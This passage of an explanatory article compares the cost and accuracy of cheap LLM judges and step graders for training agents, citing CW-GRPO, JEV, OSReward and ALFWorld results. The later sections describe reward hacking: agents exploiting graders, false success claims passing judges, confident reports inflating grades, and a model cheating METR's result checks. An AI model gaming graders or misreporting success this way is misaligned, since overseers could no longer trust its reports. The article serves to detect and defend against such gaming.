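where R(i) is its grade, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets a signal of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. A positive signal makes the model more likely to repeat what it did.

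Every step of a run gets the same signal, so a successful run reinforces its pointless steps along with its useful ones. If all eight attempts fail, their grades are equal and the model learns nothing about the task from comparing them. This is common early in training. In the first round of the experiments by Fan and colleagues, every attempt failed on 9 of 16 household tasks and 14 of 16 shopping tasks.

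Grading each step helps with both problems. The grades separate useful steps from useless ones within a run, even when no attempt succeeds. But the number of grades grows with the length of the runs. The 19,200 household runs averaged about 25 steps each, so one training run needed about 480,000 step grades.

### A judge for every search round

*Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such a judge adds to the cost of training. Its method, CW-GRPO, trains agents that answer factual questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia in at most ten rounds. A program compares the final answer with the correct one. The judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B, then decides whether each search found new and relevant information and whether the agent reasoned correctly. A search round counts only if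 it passes both tests.

In a successful run, the method gives the learning signal only to the search rounds that count. If two of four rounds count, those two get twice the normal signal and the others get none, so the average stays the same. In a failed run, every round gets an equal signal because it is hard to tell which one caused the failure. A search may find nothing simply because the information isn't in the collection.

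Standard training took 8.8 hours on 4 GPUs, and training with the judge took 11.7 hours on 5. Clock time rose by about 33%, the figure the paper reports, but GPU-hours, which determine the bill, rose by about 66%, from 35.2 to 58.5. The judge's own GPU accounts for half of that increase. The rest comes from the four training GPUs, which each ran 2.9 hours longer, presumably because they were waiting for the judge. A team using this method could reduce the cost by not judging failed runs, since the judge's verdicts don't affect them.

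The gain was small, with the share of correct answers rising from 29.9% to 31.4% for an agent with 8 billion parameters and from 21.0% to 22.3% for a smaller one. On a test of 400 questions, 1.5 points is six questions, which chance could explain. A milder setting of the method scored 29.7%, slightly below standard training. A fairer test would have given standard training 66% more GPU-hours, to see whether extra training helps as much as the judge.

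The judge seems sound on this task. Its judgments matched a human annotator's on 93 of 97 search rounds, but the team had refined its instructions using human labels, so they may match less often on new rounds.

### Small decision models as step graders

A decision model answers a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question with a probability instead of writing text. JEV, a commercial decision model, costs $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, less than half the input price of GPT-6 Luna. Two papers from late 2026 used JEV to grade every step during training.

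In experiments by Fan and colleagues, JEV read each run after it ended and estimated the probability that each step had made progress. The training method compared this estimate with the average for all attempts at the same task and added the difference to the learning signal. The agent, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The success rate rose from 66% to 90% on ALFWorld and from 59% to 72% on WebShop.

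Grading cost about $19 per ALFWorld training run and took less than 2% of the time. The 2% understates its share of the cost, because JEV runs on its provider's computers. At a hypothetical $1 per GPU-hour, the 60 hours of training would cost $60, and grading would be about a quarter of the total bill. Grading also recovered part of its cost, because the agents learned to finish in fewer steps. This made training 5 to 10 hours shorter than without step grades on the same type of GPU.

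In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent of the same size on the same two environments and paid JEV's provider $22 to $30 per training run. With step grades, the agent completed 82.9% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 72.8% without them, and 71.4% of the WebShop tasks, compared with 56.8%. The lower figures come from an earlier paper rather than new runs. JEV completed only 42.9% of the ALFWorld tasks when it chose the actions itself, so a grader can be useful even if it is worse at the task than the agent it helps to train.

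The result depended on the question JEV was asked. When it estimated after each action whether the agent would complete the task, success on ALFWorld was 69.3%, lower than with no step grades. JEV was given the whole run, so it scored every action nearly the same. When JEV was instead asked whether each action had helped, useful actions scored clearly higher than useless ones.

### What the cheap graders miss

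Fan and colleagues also compared JEV's price with that of Claude Sonnet 5, which they treat as a frontier judge, on four public tests that involve finding errors in a record. JEV cost $0.06 to $0.73 per 1,000 items and Claude cost $10.7 to $27.2. JEV took about 0.3 seconds per item and Claude 7 to 10 seconds. Three of the tests consist of written reasoning, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and the fourth uses records of agents, but none uses runs from training. The comparison leaves out accuracy, so it doesn't show how many more errors JEV makes.

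Liu, Zhu and colleagues measured the accuracy of judges on 462 recorded ALFWorld runs. In a run where five actions each completed a subgoal, for example, they took the five actions the judge scored highest and counted how many of the subgoal-completing actions were missing. They did the same for actions that had no effect, using the judge's lowest scores. The table gives the miss rates for five judges.

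| Judge | Type | Useful actions missed | Actions without effect missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider v1.2 | Decision model | 36.5% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" | General model | 41.8% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written score | General model | 49.6% | 80.8% |
| GPT Decisions | Decision model | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna, written score | General model | 54.1% | 78.4% |

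Decider v1.2 is a version of Qwen3.8-27B that its developer trained further for such decisions, and GPT Decisions is built on GPT-6 Luna. Each was more accurate than its parent model's written scores and cost less (43% less for Decider, 28% less for GPT Decisions). However, reading the probabilities that Qwen gives to "yes" and "no" caught more of the actions that had no effect than Decider did, at about 1.5 times Decider's cost.

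The best of these judges missed more than a third of the useful actions. The general models were small and ran with reasoning off, so the test doesn't show how much accuracy a team loses by not paying for a frontier judge. It covers only short text-game runs of at most 30 actions.

Decision models also do worse when they can't see how a run ends. In one run, the agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet, but it put the mug away cold, then took it out and heated it. When JEV saw the run only up to each action, it scored putting the cold mug away at 0.79 and opening the microwave at 0.20. When it saw the whole run, it scored them at 0.60 and 0.76. A team can therefore use such a model to grade finished runs but shouldn't rely on it to stop a bad run early.

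### Grading 100,000 runs

The table scales up the published prices to a training of 100,000 runs, about five times the size of those by Fan and colleagues. The rows cover different work, because the records differ in length and some graders give one verdict while others grade every step.

| Grader | What it grades | Cost for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | Error-finding items | $6–73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Error-finding items | $1,070–2,720 |
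| JEV | Every step of ALFWorld runs, up to 24 steps per request | About $98 |
| JEV | Every action of ALFWorld and WebShop runs, one per request | $116–157 |
| GPT-5.5 | One verdict per computer-use run | About $4,400 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One verdict per computer-use run | About $9,800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | Four labels per step of long desktop runs | About $82,000 |
| People | One reading of 20 minutes per run | About 33,000 hours |

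The GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus rows come from *OSReward*, where judging all 1,019 runs once cost $45 with GPT-5.5 and about $100 with Claude Opus. The $82,000 figure is based on the 82 cents per run that Wang and colleagues paid for the best judge on OSWorld-Pro. At $50 an hour, the 33,000 hours of human reading would cost nearly $1.7 million.

Grading a small agent's runs can cost far more than training it. At the speed of the ALFWorld experiments, 100,000 runs would take about 310 GPU-hours, or $310 at the hypothetical $1 per hour. Grading with JEV would add roughly a third to that cost, while the OSWorld-Pro judge would cost more than 260 times as much as the GPUs. A larger agent on longer tasks would cost more to run, so grading would take a smaller share of its budget.

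JEV's low cost also depends on short runs. If it graded each action of a 200-step run in a separate request, reading all 400,000 tokens each time, one run would take 80 million tokens and cost $3.36. Grading 100,000 such runs would cost $336,000. Grading 24 steps per request would take only nine requests per run and reduce the total for all 100,000 runs to about $15,000. Both totals assume that the model accepts such long inputs. Fan and colleagues kept their inputs short by cutting each ALFWorld observation to 400 characters, but the same limit would remove most of a long error message.

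### Training against a flawed grader

The main objection to cheap graders is that agents learn to exploit their errors during training. A grader's mistakes in an evaluation only distort the agent's score, but in training they also change the agent, because any behaviour that earns high grades becomes more common, even if the grades are wrong.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 30% of the tasks it really attempts, and a judge that is otherwise perfect passes 90% of the runs in which the agent falsely claims success. At first only 1% of runs contain a false claim, so the judge is wrong on 0.9% of runs and would agree closely with human labels. But a false claim passes three times as often as a real attempt, so training makes false claims more common. When half of the runs contain one, the judge is wrong on 45% of runs.

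All 27 models that *OSReward* tested as judges made the same mistake most often: they accepted an unfinished task as a success. On the 284 hardest runs, the best judge caught only about 70% of the failures, and Qwen3-VL-30B, a small open model, caught 1.5%. The judges also relied heavily on the agent's own account. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while showing the judge a different set of screenshots changed only 5–7%. An agent in training could therefore raise its grades by writing a more confident report.

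Fan and colleagues measured how training can exploit a grader. For comparison with JEV, they used a simple rule that scored a step 0 if it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 otherwise. Within eight rounds, the agent was making fewer of the useless moves the rule penalised. But it also spent more of its steps looking around, checking what it was carrying and examining objects, which satisfied the rule but did nothing for the task.

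At round 60, the agent trained with the rule succeeded on 11.7% of the validation tasks, compared with 32.0% for an agent without step grades and 71.1% for one with JEV's grades. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gaps are large. The rule had helped at round 10, so a short pilot would have made it look like a good grader.

The agent didn't appear to exploit JEV in the same way. In the first 25 rounds of one ALFWorld training session, failed runs almost never had a higher average step score than the typical successful run. This evidence is limited because the agent was small and JEV had access to each run's outcome. A stronger agent might find errors that this one didn't.

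Even reasonable grades can train an agent to do the wrong thing. In a WebShop pilot, JEV gave low scores to purchases because the untrained agent kept buying the wrong products, while searches scored well. Within three rounds, runs ending in a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each step only with others of the same kind, such as purchases with other purchases. A team can spot the problem before training by checking the average score for each kind of action in the first round. If the actions that complete a task score below average, the grades will discourage them.

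### Programs, audits and stronger judges

The best protection against a cheap grader's errors is to let a program decide whether the run succeeded and use the grader only to divide the credit among the steps. In CW-GRPO, the judge's mistakes can only move credit between rounds of a successful run. JEV's scores were added to the learning signal even in failed runs, which let the agent learn from those runs but also gave the grader's errors more influence.

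A grading program has to check the result rather than the form of the steps, because the rule that failed in ALFWorld was a program that checked form. An agent can also cheat a check of the result, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests, and many tasks have no result that a program can check.

Periodic human audits can catch tricks that both the program and the judge miss. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that people should audit a judge against human-labelled runs before trusting it. One audit isn't enough during training, because the agent keeps changing. If people read 30 of the highest-graded runs after every tenth round, 150 rounds of training require 450 readings, which take 150 hours at 20 minutes each. Reading all 19,200 runs would take 6,400 hours.

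The best place to look for tricks is in the highest-graded runs, because a trick spreads only if it earns good grades. Reading thirty of these runs will usually catch a trick that appears in a tenth of them, though measuring the judge's overall accuracy still takes a random sample. Between audits, a program can count how often the agent uses each kind of action. These counts would have shown the growing share of looking and examining in ALFWorld, and the falling number of purchases in WebShop, before the next audit.

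A stronger judge can also regrade a sample. Regrading 2% of 100,000 runs at 82 cents each costs $1,640. But the stronger judge may share the cheaper one's errors. In *OSReward*, the top judges tended to fail on the same runs, and a majority vote of three was only about a point more accurate than the best one alone. Regrading is also noisy, since the same judge changed 6–9% of its verdicts when rerun with some randomness in its answers. A team should therefore measure how often the two judges disagree at the start of training, and have people read the disputed runs if that rate clearly rises.

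Another option is to train the cheap grader against its known weakness. *OSReward* trained two small open models on verdicts from several strong judges, using only runs on which almost all the judges agreed. A second stage of training targeted false claims of success. These models cost 30 to 60 times less than the frontier judges. The larger one was right on 85.6% of all runs, compared with 89.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, but it caught only 60% of the failures among the hardest runs, compared with 70% for Opus. An agent in training is most likely to learn to imitate those failures, so a team that uses such a model still needs to check its high grades.
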